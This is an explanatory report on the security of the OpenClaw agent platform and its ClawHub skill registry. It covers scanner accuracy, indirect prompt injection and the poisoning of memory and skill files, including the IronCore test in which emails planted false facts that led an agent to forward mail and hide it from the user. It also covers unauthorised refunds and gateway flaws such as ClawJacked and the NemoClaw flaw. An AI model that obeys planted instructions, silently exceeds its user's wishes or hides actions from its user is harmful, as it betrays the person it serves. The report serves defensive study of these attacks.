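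The set of scanners keeps changing. In the September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, VirusTotal supplied one of the four parts of each skill's audit page. By late November, only the other three parts remained. ClawHub may still use VirusTotal without showing its results. If not, the loss could matter, since VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious in May.

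### What the user sees

A skill's page shows one of six audit results.

| Result | What it means for the user |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings first, though the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | Take extra care, because the audit found a high-impact concern |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audit has not finished |
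| Error | The audit could not finish |

A separate risk level (low, medium or high) shows how much power the skill has when someone uses it as intended. A legitimate skill for posting on social media might get "Review" and medium risk because it can act through the user's account. OpenClaw hides low-confidence audit findings and warns that even a "Pass" doesn't replace the user's judgement.

The May audit page shows how this works for a harmless tool, a scanner for authors to run before publishing. It got a "Review" with three findings. If somebody pointed the scanner at the wrong folder, it could read private files and print any passwords it found into a log. An author deciding whether to use it would want to know about that risk, which does not reflect badly on the scanner's developer.

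Since June, each skill has also had a Skill Card, a summary of who published it, where it came from, what it can do and what ClawScan found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information and doesn't rely on the publisher's description. The cards follow a format from NVIDIA, which calls a skill "verified" only if it has been catalogued, scanned, signed and documented. A digital signature would let users confirm that nobody had altered the files since the review. In May, signing was still a proposal at ClawHub.

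A warning on a web page may never reach the agent. Hossain and colleagues installed a skill called `update` that VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both rated suspicious. They then asked an agent using Claude Sonnet a routine question about versions. Without asking for confirmation, the agent fetched outside files and tried to install a trading program unrelated to updates. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, but the agent continued for another seven minutes. Users can display a Skill Card from the command line, but this only helps if they think to do it.

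### Reports, holds and bans

Any signed-in user can report a skill for malicious content, misleading descriptions, undeclared credentials or impersonation. Under an early rule, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three people had reported it.

The current reporting rules, in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, don't cover ordinary security flaws in a skill's own code. Someone who discovers that an oddly named photo can make `shrink.sh` run an attacker's command has to tell the script's author, because ClawHub doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills. OpenClaw doesn't say what to do if the author never replies. The reporting system is therefore much better suited to malicious skills than to vulnerable ones.

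In serious cases, moderators can place a hold on a skill or its publisher. A hold may hide existing skills or keep the publisher's future uploads hidden until someone has reviewed the problem. Moderators can lift the hold if it was a false alarm. For severe abuse, they can ban the account, cancel its login tokens and remove its listings, and the publisher can appeal.

ClawHub has also automated part of this since the June version of OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. It now checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. If the signs are strong enough, it can send a warning, and if they persist at the next eligible check after the deadline, it may act against the account without a moderator. Checking accounts suits earlier attacks, in which two accounts published most of the malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. An attacker who spreads uploads over many accounts would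 presumably be harder to catch this way.

When ClawHub blocks a release, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and submit a new version. OpenClaw has also released ClawScan as a program that anyone can run with the settings ClawHub uses. Honest authors can find out why their skills failed, and researchers can test improvements, but an attacker can also use the program to reword a malicious skill until it passes, without uploading anything. OpenClaw says it released the scanner because its first reviewer was closed and no registry can keep up with these risks alone.

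### More skills than people to read them

Xiong and Zhang surveyed ClawHub after its fastest growth. They copied the full list of skills on 22 June and again on 14 July, and reconstructed the list for 20 March. Listings grew from 33,399 to 65,175 in the 91 days to June. People created 63% of the June listings in March and April, and the number of new listings had dropped well below its peak by May.

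In June, 77.86% of ClawHub listings had no stars or comments, and only 1.72% had a comment. Nearly all had some automated review status (99.51%) and a named owner (99.82%), so ClawHub could usually identify who had uploaded a skill. But there was seldom any sign that another person had looked at it, and even a star doesn't prove that, since users can give one without opening the files.

The researchers searched the 64,324 readable skills for signs of privileged capability and found at least one sign in 85.06% of them. Signs of shell commands appeared in 58.08% and signs of network access in 57.06%, but only 1.61% had signs of destructive actions such as deleting data. `photo-shrink` would probably be among the 85.06%, because it has the agent run a script. Skills in that group therefore deserve a look, but most of them may be safe.

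Skills with comments showed slightly more kinds of privileged capability than those with no feedback, 2.92 on average against 2.32. Users leave feedback on very few skills, but they don't seem to be ignoring the powerful ones in particular.

The top tenth of listings, about 6,500 skills, had 46.93% of all downloads, while half of the listings had 515 or fewer each. A registry short of reviewers could check the most popular skills first and cover nearly half of all downloads. This would be a sensible start, but an attacker could distort the order with fake downloads, as Silverfort showed, and somebody would have to pay the reviewers.

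Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven facts about a skill, including its downloads, stars, versions and scripts, could predict whether it would still be listed in July. Almost all were (97.54%). Across all the June listings, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among those created before the March cut-off, they were less likely to. None of the seven facts was a consistently reliable predictor. Remaining on the registry doesn't make a skill safe, and authors remove skills for many reasons. But a registry that turned download counts into a trust score in June would have relied on a pattern that was reversed among its older skills.

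During the study, outsiders lost two ways of checking the registry. A public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible after March, and by June the listing pages no longer showed the text of comments. OpenClaw has since published its scan results, which partly makes up for the loss.

### Scanners that rarely agree

Those results appear in *ClawHub Security Signals*, by two employees of the OpenClaw Foundation and four of NVIDIA. The dataset covers the latest versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May. For each skill, it gives ClawScan's verdict and the results from VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's static scanner, which searches text and code for known dangerous patterns. ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Users might soon learn to ignore a "suspicious" label that appears on more than a third of the registry's skills.

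At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners look for different things. For example, the skill `granola` openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files using an existing login. SkillSpector gave it a score of 100 because of the access it has, while ClawScan gave it a clean verdict because that access fits its purpose. The skill contains nothing an antivirus program should flag.

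Another skill, `browse`, got a malicious verdict for promoting ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot protections. It may do what its user wants while harming the websites they visit. ClawHub's "malicious" label therefore covers some tools for abusing other people as well as skills built to harm their own users.

The researchers emphasise that SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of suspicious skills but only 6.8% of malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious ones. They take this as evidence that malware and excessive authority are separate problems that need separate tools. That may be true, but the 6.8% is weak support for it because, as they also report, 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others, so the data can't show how many of the 192 it would have missed.

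The researchers don't estimate how many skills on ClawHub are malicious, because no person has checked the published verdicts, which came almost entirely from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also acknowledge that a different model might set a different threshold between clean and suspicious, and that SkillSpector, which also uses a language model, may agree with ClawScan because both make the same mistakes. The data come from one registry on one day and are mostly in English. Above all, the dataset shows how often scanners agree, and two scanners can agree and both be wrong. The researchers propose adding human judgements on disputed skills but don't promise to do so.

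### Testing the scanners against people

Xiong and Zhang ran a small test of this kind. They first counted disagreements among ClawHub's language-model scanner, its static scanner and VirusTotal. All three had covered 61,990 of the June listings. At least one flagged 24,148 of these and all three flagged 446, so they disagreed on 23,702 (38%).

To find out which scanner was right, the researchers kept only skills whose current version was identical to the copy in a March archive. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of the 276 skills that remained. The researchers grouped the skills by the scanners' flags and, for unflagged skills, by signs of privileged capability, then drew 180 at random from the groups. Two experienced reviewers judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag.

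*Sensitivity* is the share of skills that deserved a flag and got one from the scanner. *Specificity* is the share of skills that didn't deserve a flag and didn't get one. *Precision* is the share of flagged skills that deserved a flag. The results below weight each sampled skill by the number of skills it represents in the pool of 276, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
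|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The language model found the most problems and raised the most false alarms. Among skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, 24.16% by weight deserved a flag, or about 37 of the 154 in the pool.

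A precision of 67.40% may suggest that two out of three flags on ClawHub are right. That holds only where problems are as common as they were in this pool, in which about 39% of the skills deserved a flag. Precision falls steeply when problems are rare. Suppose that 650 of 65,000 skills were dangerous, or 1%, and the language-model scanner performed as it did in the test:

- It would catch about 397 dangerous skills (650 × 0.6106) and miss 253.
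- It would wrongly flag about 12,046 of the 64,350 others (64,350 × 0.1872).

About one flag in 31 would point to a dangerous skill. Checking all 12,443 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about a year of full-time work, and 253 dangerous skills would remain on the registry.

This example doesn't estimate how well ClawHub catches malware. The reviewers flagged any definite concern that deserved human attention, including risks to privacy or money, which is a much broader category than malice. The scanner may do better or worse on skills built to harm their users. The 276 skills were also only 0.4% of the registry and had not changed since March, so they may not resemble newer uploads. ClawHub has changed its scanners since then. The basic difficulty would remain even with better numbers, because a small rate of false alarms produces a long list of wrongly flagged skills when nearly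 all skills are harmless.

### Whether newer detectors would help

SkillVetBench, a system built by Hossain and colleagues, has a language model judge each skill, then runs some of the flagged ones in a sandbox and records their commands, file changes and network traffic. They tested it on 100 skills from ClawHub and report that it flagged all 78 that they describe as confirmed malicious and none of the 22 harmless ones. ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78, and VirusTotal flagged 15. Of the 19 skills in the prompt injection category, ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none.

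Readers have good reason to doubt the perfect score. The share of skills judged vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which language model acted as judge. If those were the same 100 skills, the judge that gave the 95% figure must have found fault with at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones. Several of the reported faults are also closer to carelessness than to malice. For example, one skill for the social network Xiaohongshu passed on user input without checking it, and the worst behaviour in the sandbox came after the researchers sent it hostile prompts. Some skills labelled "confirmed malicious" may therefore be merely vulnerable.

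The sandbox is still a useful addition, because ClawScan never runs a skill and some attacks appear only when a skill runs. The sandbox confirmed harmful behaviour in six of the 78 cases. The other 72 remained "suspicious", and someone would still have to decide what to do about them.

SkillLite, by Ou and colleagues, is meant to run a small language model on an ordinary computer, so that users don't have to send private code to an outside company. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages from the whole folder. The model then reads SKILL.md and works out what the skill should need to do its job. A photo tool needs to read pictures but has no obvious use for browser passwords. The model then compares those needs with the collected passages and gives a verdict. When the researchers removed the step that works out the skill's purpose, the share of malicious skills SkillLite caught on one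 benchmark fell from 96.1% to 29.2%. This supports ClawScan's approach of checking whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose.

The most relevant test ran detectors on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed in public registries, plus 299 harmless ones. The last three columns below apply each detector's rates to the same imaginary registry of 65,000 skills, 650 of them dangerous.

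| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Caught of 650 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 73.7% | 4.8% | 479 | 171 | 3,089 |
| Tencent's A.I.G | 87.3% | 16.7% | 567 | 83 | 10,746 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, with a language model | 81.5% | 26.4% | 530 | 120 | 16,988 |
| SkillSpector, with a language model | 20.9% | 20.7% | 136 | 514 | 13,320 |
| SkillWard | 7.1% | 0.3% | 46 | 604 | 193 |

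In this test, SkillSpector flagged malicious and harmless skills at almost the same rate, so its flags barely helped to tell them apart. But the researchers ran it with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and fairly old model, and also ran A.I.G with a small model, so ClawHub's versions may perform much better. One attacker made more than half of the malicious skills, so a detector can get a large part of its score just by recognising that attacker's habits.

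On these figures, SkillLite would cut the time reviewers need to check every flag, at ten minutes each, from a year to 15 weeks. About one flag in seven would point to a malicious skill, and SkillLite would still miss about a quarter of the malicious skills. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 0.74% of harmless skills, less than a sixth of its present rate. SkillWard already does better than that, but it catches only one malicious skill in 14.

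A detector like SkillLite could shorten the queue for human reviewers, but a registry that let it block skills without human review would turn away many honest authors. SkillLite would wrongly flag 48 of every 1,000 harmless releases, and OpenClaw says ClawHub scans thousands of releases a day.

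## Attacks through messages, web pages and memory

Even if ClawHub blocked every hostile skill, attackers could still reach an assistant through what it reads. In an *indirect prompt injection* attack, they plant instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent opens during a legitimate task. OpenClaw's sender checks don't stop this, because the owner requested the task.

### From an email to an action

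`gog` is a legitimate skill for using Gmail and other Google services. ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me* reproduces part of its SKILL.md, which has example commands for searching the mailbox and sending a message. The skill requests account-wide permission to read, send and modify mail.

In the earlier example of the parent's inbox, the model reads this skill, runs the search command for school notices and gets back ten emails, one of which contains a request for the bank statement. If the model follows the request, it runs a second search and then the send command. Both commands work as the skill's author intended and use access the parent has already granted.

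This kind of theft requires access to private data, exposure to text that outsiders can write, and a way to send data out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the combination a "toxic flow" or "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but a mailbox provides them all. A user can also combine them by installing separate skills, for example one that reads private notes, one that reads a forum and one that posts to a chat. A scanner that checks each skill alone would miss the combination. Some attacks don't need all three, since an instruction to delete files does damage without sending anything out.

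Snyk flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills for fetching third-party content, which can bring an outsider's words into the prompt. Nine of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh can do the same. These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone has attacked those skills. They also leave out agents that open web pages with OpenClaw's own browser and search tools, which need no skill.

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a complete attack through a web page. An OpenClaw agent retrieved a page with a hidden instruction, dropped the user's task and printed the text the attacker had chosen.

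### How often direct attacks work

OpenClaw's first defence is to mark outside text as untrusted. OpenClaw also strips this text of the special codes that some models use to show where a new speaker's turn begins. Otherwise, an email containing such a code could pass for an instruction from the system.

With a strong model, this setup can withstand many amateur attacks. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an OpenClaw assistant called Fiu and make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and none got the file.

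The conditions favoured Fiu. Its instructions named the file to protect and barred it from replying to emails, so attackers got little feedback. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of other emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval began processing each one separately. Even if every email had been an equally good and independent attempt, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000. Willison (2026) agrees that such attacks have become much harder, but advises against deploying a system in which one successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

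Opus 4.6 did worse in a more systematic test. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built LivePI, a benchmark that attacks agents like OpenClaw through seven kinds of input, including emails, web pages, downloaded files and group chats. The attacker's goals include stealing protected information and changing security settings. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest and highest rates among the five models listed in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026). Opus 4.6 probably did worse here than in the Fiu test, where no attack succeeded, because LivePI covers more routes and goals. Fiu had to protect only one file from one kind of message.

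Newer models resist these attacks better, though not uniformly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an 8.5% chance of at least one success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Anthropic's models, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The two companies' figures come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which company's models are safer. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of this kind.

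In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks. At that rate, an attacker who made 330 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts on one assistant are rarely independent, but the number of attempts still matters because sending many emails takes little effort.

The software around the model also matters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that in September 2026 a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed.

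### The IronCore test

In April 2026, Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs tried to reproduce published attacks on OpenClaw and at first failed. Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes tests on an assistant that ran on ChatGPT 5.4 and summarised new emails every hour. Walsh sent it fake messages from the user, foreign-language instructions, encoded text and hostile poems. The assistant warned the user about many of them and described one as "a cute little prompt-injection test wrapped in a poem". Walsh notes that the published demonstrations either used older or open-source models or didn't name the model.

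But the failed attacks left traces in the daily memory files that OpenClaw's agent keeps so that it can follow up on earlier conversations. The agent had copied parts of the hostile emails into these files, without the markers that labeled the emails as untrusted or the model's own warnings. One entry was a to-do item to archive emails with attachments to the attacker's address.

OpenClaw loads the latest two days of these daily notes when the user starts a new session, and the agent can search older ones. The hourly email job didn't load any of these notes, but it did load `MEMORY.md`, the long-term memory file included in every session. An optional feature called "dreaming" goes through the daily notes every few days and moves recurring facts into that file. An attacker therefore has to make a false statement recur to get it into long-term memory.

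Over several days, Walsh sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was the user's other account. OpenClaw instructs scheduled jobs not to message external recipients on their own, so Walsh also insisted in the emails that the address was "internal". After the third email, the hourly job wrote the claim into `MEMORY.md` without waiting for dreaming. Walsh had never mentioned `USER.md`, another file that every session reads, but the job added the claim there too. Walsh says that establishing a false fact rarely took more than four emails if they were spaced out.

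After that, the attacker could give the agent orders. An email from the supposed second account told the agent to change the script that fetched new mail so that it forwarded everything to the attacker. The email also told the agent to leave the attacker's emails out of the hourly summaries. The agent did both without ever telling the user.

Walsh could read the assistant's logs, which a real attacker could not. When the first orders failed, Walsh used the logs to find out why and then sent the exact command the assistant needed. The user had also received summaries of the earlier emails and might have become suspicious. Walsh, who also played the victim, felt that deleting the emails was enough because the assistant seemed to be handling the problem, but the claims remained in the transcripts and daily notes. The test shows that the attack is possible on one setup, but Walsh gives no success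 rate, and OpenClaw has changed considerably since April.

Other experiments found that planted memories can outlast the conversation that introduced them. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a live OpenClaw agent at first refused to make unauthorised refunds. Researchers then planted a memory that its owner habitually issued such refunds. When asked in a new session to "handle the usual refund pass", the agent paid out six refunds worth $867.97. Deng and colleagues planted a false rule that made OpenClaw reject harmless requests in later sessions. Lakera, an AI security company, used only Discord chat messages to gradually change an agent's memory until the agent opened a reverse shell on a test machine.

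### When the text reaches a skill file

Skills can also carry an attacker's text into later sessions, and even a skill written without malicious intent can make this possible. Moltbook's skill, for example, updated itself. In the version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reproduce, each update also replaced the file of instructions that the agent followed every few hours, so Moltbook's operator could change the agent's recurring tasks as well as the skill. The files went directly from the website to the user's disk, so a registry could not check them. The researchers inferred the risk from this design and did not demonstrate an attack.

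In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a skill contains hostile instructions. They added such instructions to 23 skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. For each of 202 pairs of an attack and a task, they checked whether the agent did the user's task and whether it carried out the attack.

In 76 of the pairs, the instruction was plainly harmful, such as one to encrypt the user's documents, send the password to the attacker and delete the originals. In the other 126, whether the instruction was harmful depended on context. For example, a skill for making presentations told the agent to back up every edited file to "our central server", which could be company policy or theft, depending on who owns the server. The researchers therefore tested these instructions with no policy, with a policy that allowed the action,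 and with one that forbade it.

With no policy, agents carried out between 41.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions. Some users would want the backup, so not every case is a failure. For three models the researchers examined more closely, a policy forbidding the action lowered the average from 46.8% to 26.1%. The average rose back to 43.7% when the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, which the model reads before it opens the skill.

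Success rates for the plainly harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% for Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Attacks succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. The attacks were simple, and the researchers expect that tailoring them to one agent could make them much more successful.

Marking outside text is little help with skills, because it assumes that the text is data, like an email, and shouldn't contain instructions. A skill consists of instructions, so the model has to work out which ones the user would approve, and the answer may depend on facts it doesn't have.

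The models in *Skill-Inject* are now about a year old, but later tests of skill files also found high rates:

- *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) used 139 *Skill-Inject* cases to test defences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attack in 36% of cases without added defences and 7.2% with the most effective one, according to Wizwand's *Prompt Injection Attack Mitigation on Skill-Inject 139 sandboxes (full set)* (2026).
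- Yang et al. (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, had language models write the hostile skills. Google's Gemini CLI tried to run harmful commands in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72% to 74%.
- *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested whether a planted skill file could get seven models to meet harmful requests that they nearly always refused without it. The success rate ranged from 13.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash to 68.9% for a Gemma 4 model.

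Yang et al. also looked at why attacks failed. The agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 1.99% of all runs. In most of the other failures, they overlooked the hostile step or mentioned it without carrying it out. A low success rate may therefore partly reflect inattention, which a clearer malicious instruction could overcome.

### Spread from one agent to another

In OpenClaw, hostile text can spread through shared memory files, sub-agents and agents' default access to each other's sessions. For example, a sub-agent that reads a hostile page could pass the attacker's instructions to the main agent in its findings.

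There is much less evidence for such spread than for poisoned memory. In Walsh's test and the refund test, text passed from one session to a later session of the same assistant. The best measurement of how models respond to messages that appear to come from other agents is in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI gave models a browsing task on a computer that had no internet connection but had a simulated message board stored in the browser. Posts urged the agent to reveal private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

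OpenAI wrote the posts itself and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't predict what happens in ordinary use. The test also didn't require one agent to pass anything on to the next. OpenAI says that it has seen agents working for the same user communicate with each other in its coding software, but that its measurements don't cover this. Such communication is the closest case to several agents sharing an OpenClaw gateway.

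Walsh describes another route but does not test it. At one investment firm, a single agent reads the emails, chats and documents of 20 employees. An attacker could send the same false claim once to each of several employees. Each would see only one odd email, but the agent would read the claim repeatedly and could treat it as fact. The attack is plausible given how dreaming works. None of the experiments above produced an instruction that copied itself from one user's assistant to another's.

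### Reader agents and stronger models

OpenClaw recommends giving untrusted material to a *reader agent*, which has read-only tools or none and summarises the material for the main agent. If an email asks for the user's bank statement, a reader without tools can't fetch or send it.

The weak point is the summary, because a reader agent might accurately report an attacker's claim that the user has a second address, and the main agent would then receive that claim in another agent's words. Walsh's attack similarly depended on the assistant losing track of where text came from when it wrote its daily notes. Walsh recommends that developers keep summaries of untrusted text marked as untrusted and ask users to confirm new memories. Confirmation is well suited to this attack because users can immediately tell whether an address is theirs, which the model can't do.

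OpenClaw also advises operators to use the latest and best models for any agent that has tools, and warns that smaller models are easier to hijack. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 support the advice, but the warning is less reliable. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Some models that resisted attacks still did worse at the user's tasks when hostile text was present. Only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its score on those tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, so attackers may be able to stop an assistant from doing its job even when they can't take it over.

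A stronger model might not have prevented the IronCore attack, since ChatGPT 5.4 recognised many of the hostile emails and still saved their claims. Walsh advises users to review the memory files regularly, keep a record of every change, and make as many files as possible read-only for the agent. In the test, the altered script would have kept forwarding the user's mail even after the memory was corrected.

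## Flaws in the platform code and exposed installations

Walsh needed several days and a series of emails to take over an assistant. A flaw in the gateway's own code can let an attacker skip those steps, and it affects even people who have never installed a skill. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw published 535 security advisories, each a public notice of a flaw and its fix.

### A website that reaches the local gateway

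By default, the gateway accepts only local connections, but these include connections from the user's browser, which runs code from every page the user opens. In February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw, known as ClawJacked, that let code on a malicious web page connect to the gateway. This was possible because browsers don't block this type of connection as they block many other requests between sites.

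The gateway then treated the page as a trusted local program. It limited wrong password guesses from other machines but not from its own, so the page could try hundreds of passwords a second. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a trusted device without asking the user. The attacker could then give the agent orders, read the gateway's logs and run commands on connected nodes. In the researchers' demonstration, nothing on the screen showed that this was happening.

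The attack relied on a password that a person had chosen. The gateway can also use a token, a long random string that is impractical to guess, so operators with tokens were much safer. But in January, the security company DepthFirst had found a different flaw that let a malicious website steal the token itself, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw fixed that flaw in version 2026.1.29. It fixed ClawJacked in 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of the report.

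### Checking one thing and doing another

In April, the security company Cyera reported four more flaws. Its *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces two of them to how OpenClaw handled files in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the permitted folder, then opened it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could swap the file for a link to somewhere else on the computer.

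One of these two flaws let an attacker read files outside the sandbox, and the other let an attacker write files there. The second scored 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, because an attacker could use it to plant a program on the computer itself.

The third flaw was in how OpenClaw checked shell commands. It compared a command's text against a list of permitted commands, but the shell could fill in stored values when it ran the command, so a command that looked harmless could print an API key. In the fourth, OpenClaw verified that a local program had a valid login, but relied on the program to report whether it was acting for the owner. A program that reported this falsely could change the gateway's configuration or schedule jobs.

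To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker first needed some influence inside the system, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. The sandbox flaws made no difference to people using OpenClaw's default settings, where commands already run on the computer with the user's access. The 9.6 flaw posed the most risk to people who had set up a sandbox.

Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April, and the maintainers merged fixes the next day. OpenClaw now keeps hold of the file it has checked instead of looking it up again by name, and the gateway itself determines who the owner is. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* gives the fixed version as 2026.4.22.

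### A list that fell behind

An OpenClaw agent can change some of its own settings, which lets the owner switch models by sending a message. But a hostile email could manipulate the model into changing other settings, so OpenClaw kept a list of settings that the model was not allowed to change.

The developers maintained this list by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings to OpenClaw. According to OSV's advisory *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the unprotected settings included some that control how commands run and where credentials go. Changes to these settings could survive a restart. An attacker could therefore use one email to weaken the gateway's rules, and the rules would stay weak after the user deleted the email.

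The maintainers had to repair this protection twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) records the first fix, in version 2026.4.20, after the list had failed to cover settings for the sandbox, plugins and the gateway's login. In 2026.4.23, they replaced that list with a list of the few settings the agent *may* change, mainly for prompts, the model and when to respond to mentions, and OpenClaw now refuses changes to any others. If a developer forgets to list a new setting, the agent can't change it, which is inconvenient but doesn't create a security hole.

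The maintainers rated the flaw as high severity even though only the owner's sessions can use the tool for changing settings. They reasoned that OpenClaw trusts the owner but not the model, and this list was the barrier between the two.

### The flaw in NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's agent inside an OpenShell sandbox. In August, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) described a flaw, CVE-2026-65105, that let an attacker tamper with the agent's model from outside the sandbox. Itach and Luz's company, Oasis Security, found the flaw. Cyera, which had agreed in July to buy Oasis, published the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026).

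The flaw affected people who used Ollama, a popular program, to run the model on their own computer. Ollama normally accepts only local connections, which the sandboxed agent couldn't make, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every network the computer was connected to. Ollama has no login, and in this mode it also skips one of its two checks against hostile web pages. A web page could get past the other check with DNS rebinding, an old technique that makes the browser treat a local program as part of the attacker's site.

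The attacker could then add a hidden instruction to the template that Ollama uses to turn a conversation into text for the model. OpenClaw can't see this template, and starting a new chat doesn't reset it. The sandbox would still protect the computer's files, but it couldn't stop the model from misusing any accounts the agent was allowed to use.

Many people run a model locally to keep their data private, and NemoClaw's installer showed Ollama as running on "localhost", meaning their own machine. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE, "Local describes where the model runs. Private describes who can reach it." NVIDIA released a patch on 25 August. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported that the flaw affects Linux versions up to 0.0.25 and has a severity score of 8.1.

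### The Trail of Bits audit

Most of these discoveries came from companies that chose their own targets, but in September OpenClaw announced the results of a broader audit by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automated summary of the project's announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, with 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The auditors searched with the help of OpenAI's Codex, and people then reviewed the findings. OpenClaw fixed all the "actionable" ones in version 2026.8.1, also called 2.0, and in the long-term support version 2026.7.33.

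Several causes kept recurring. OpenClaw sometimes failed to carry permissions over when one request led to another, so a person with limited access might cause an agent to start a sub-agent without those limits. It also had several internal names for the same thing, so different parts of the program could treat it inconsistently. In other cases, it checked one resource and then acted on another. Cyera had reported this same mistake in April, so that month's fixes had repaired particular cases without preventing the mistake elsewhere.

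The auditors also found that revoking someone's access has to stop work already in progress. This matters more in OpenClaw than in most programs because a single run can last 48 hours by default.

The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. OpenAI employs Steinberger and donates to OpenClaw, so it has a stake in the results, though the 24 confirmed flaws suggest that the auditors looked hard. A bigger limitation is that the audit doesn't cover the tens of thousands of changes that the maintainers have merged since then.

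### What hundreds of advisories show

The project received 1,309 reports, about 12 a day, and published 535 of them as advisories. The maintainers rejected 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 that were presumably still open. They published 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical (13%), compared with 521 of the other 1,200 (43%). In the post that gives these figures, Steinberger complains about reports that argue only that an agent designed to run commands can run them. The project's own security policy determines what counts as invalid, so another team might have accepted more of the reports.

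Steinberger says there are so many reports because OpenClaw is famous and a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, is "a career trophy". AI has also made it much easier to search for flaws and write reports. AISLE, a company with an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, had found the flaws described in 15 of the 73 advisories that OpenClaw had published by some point in February. It attributes such results to new code that few people had examined.

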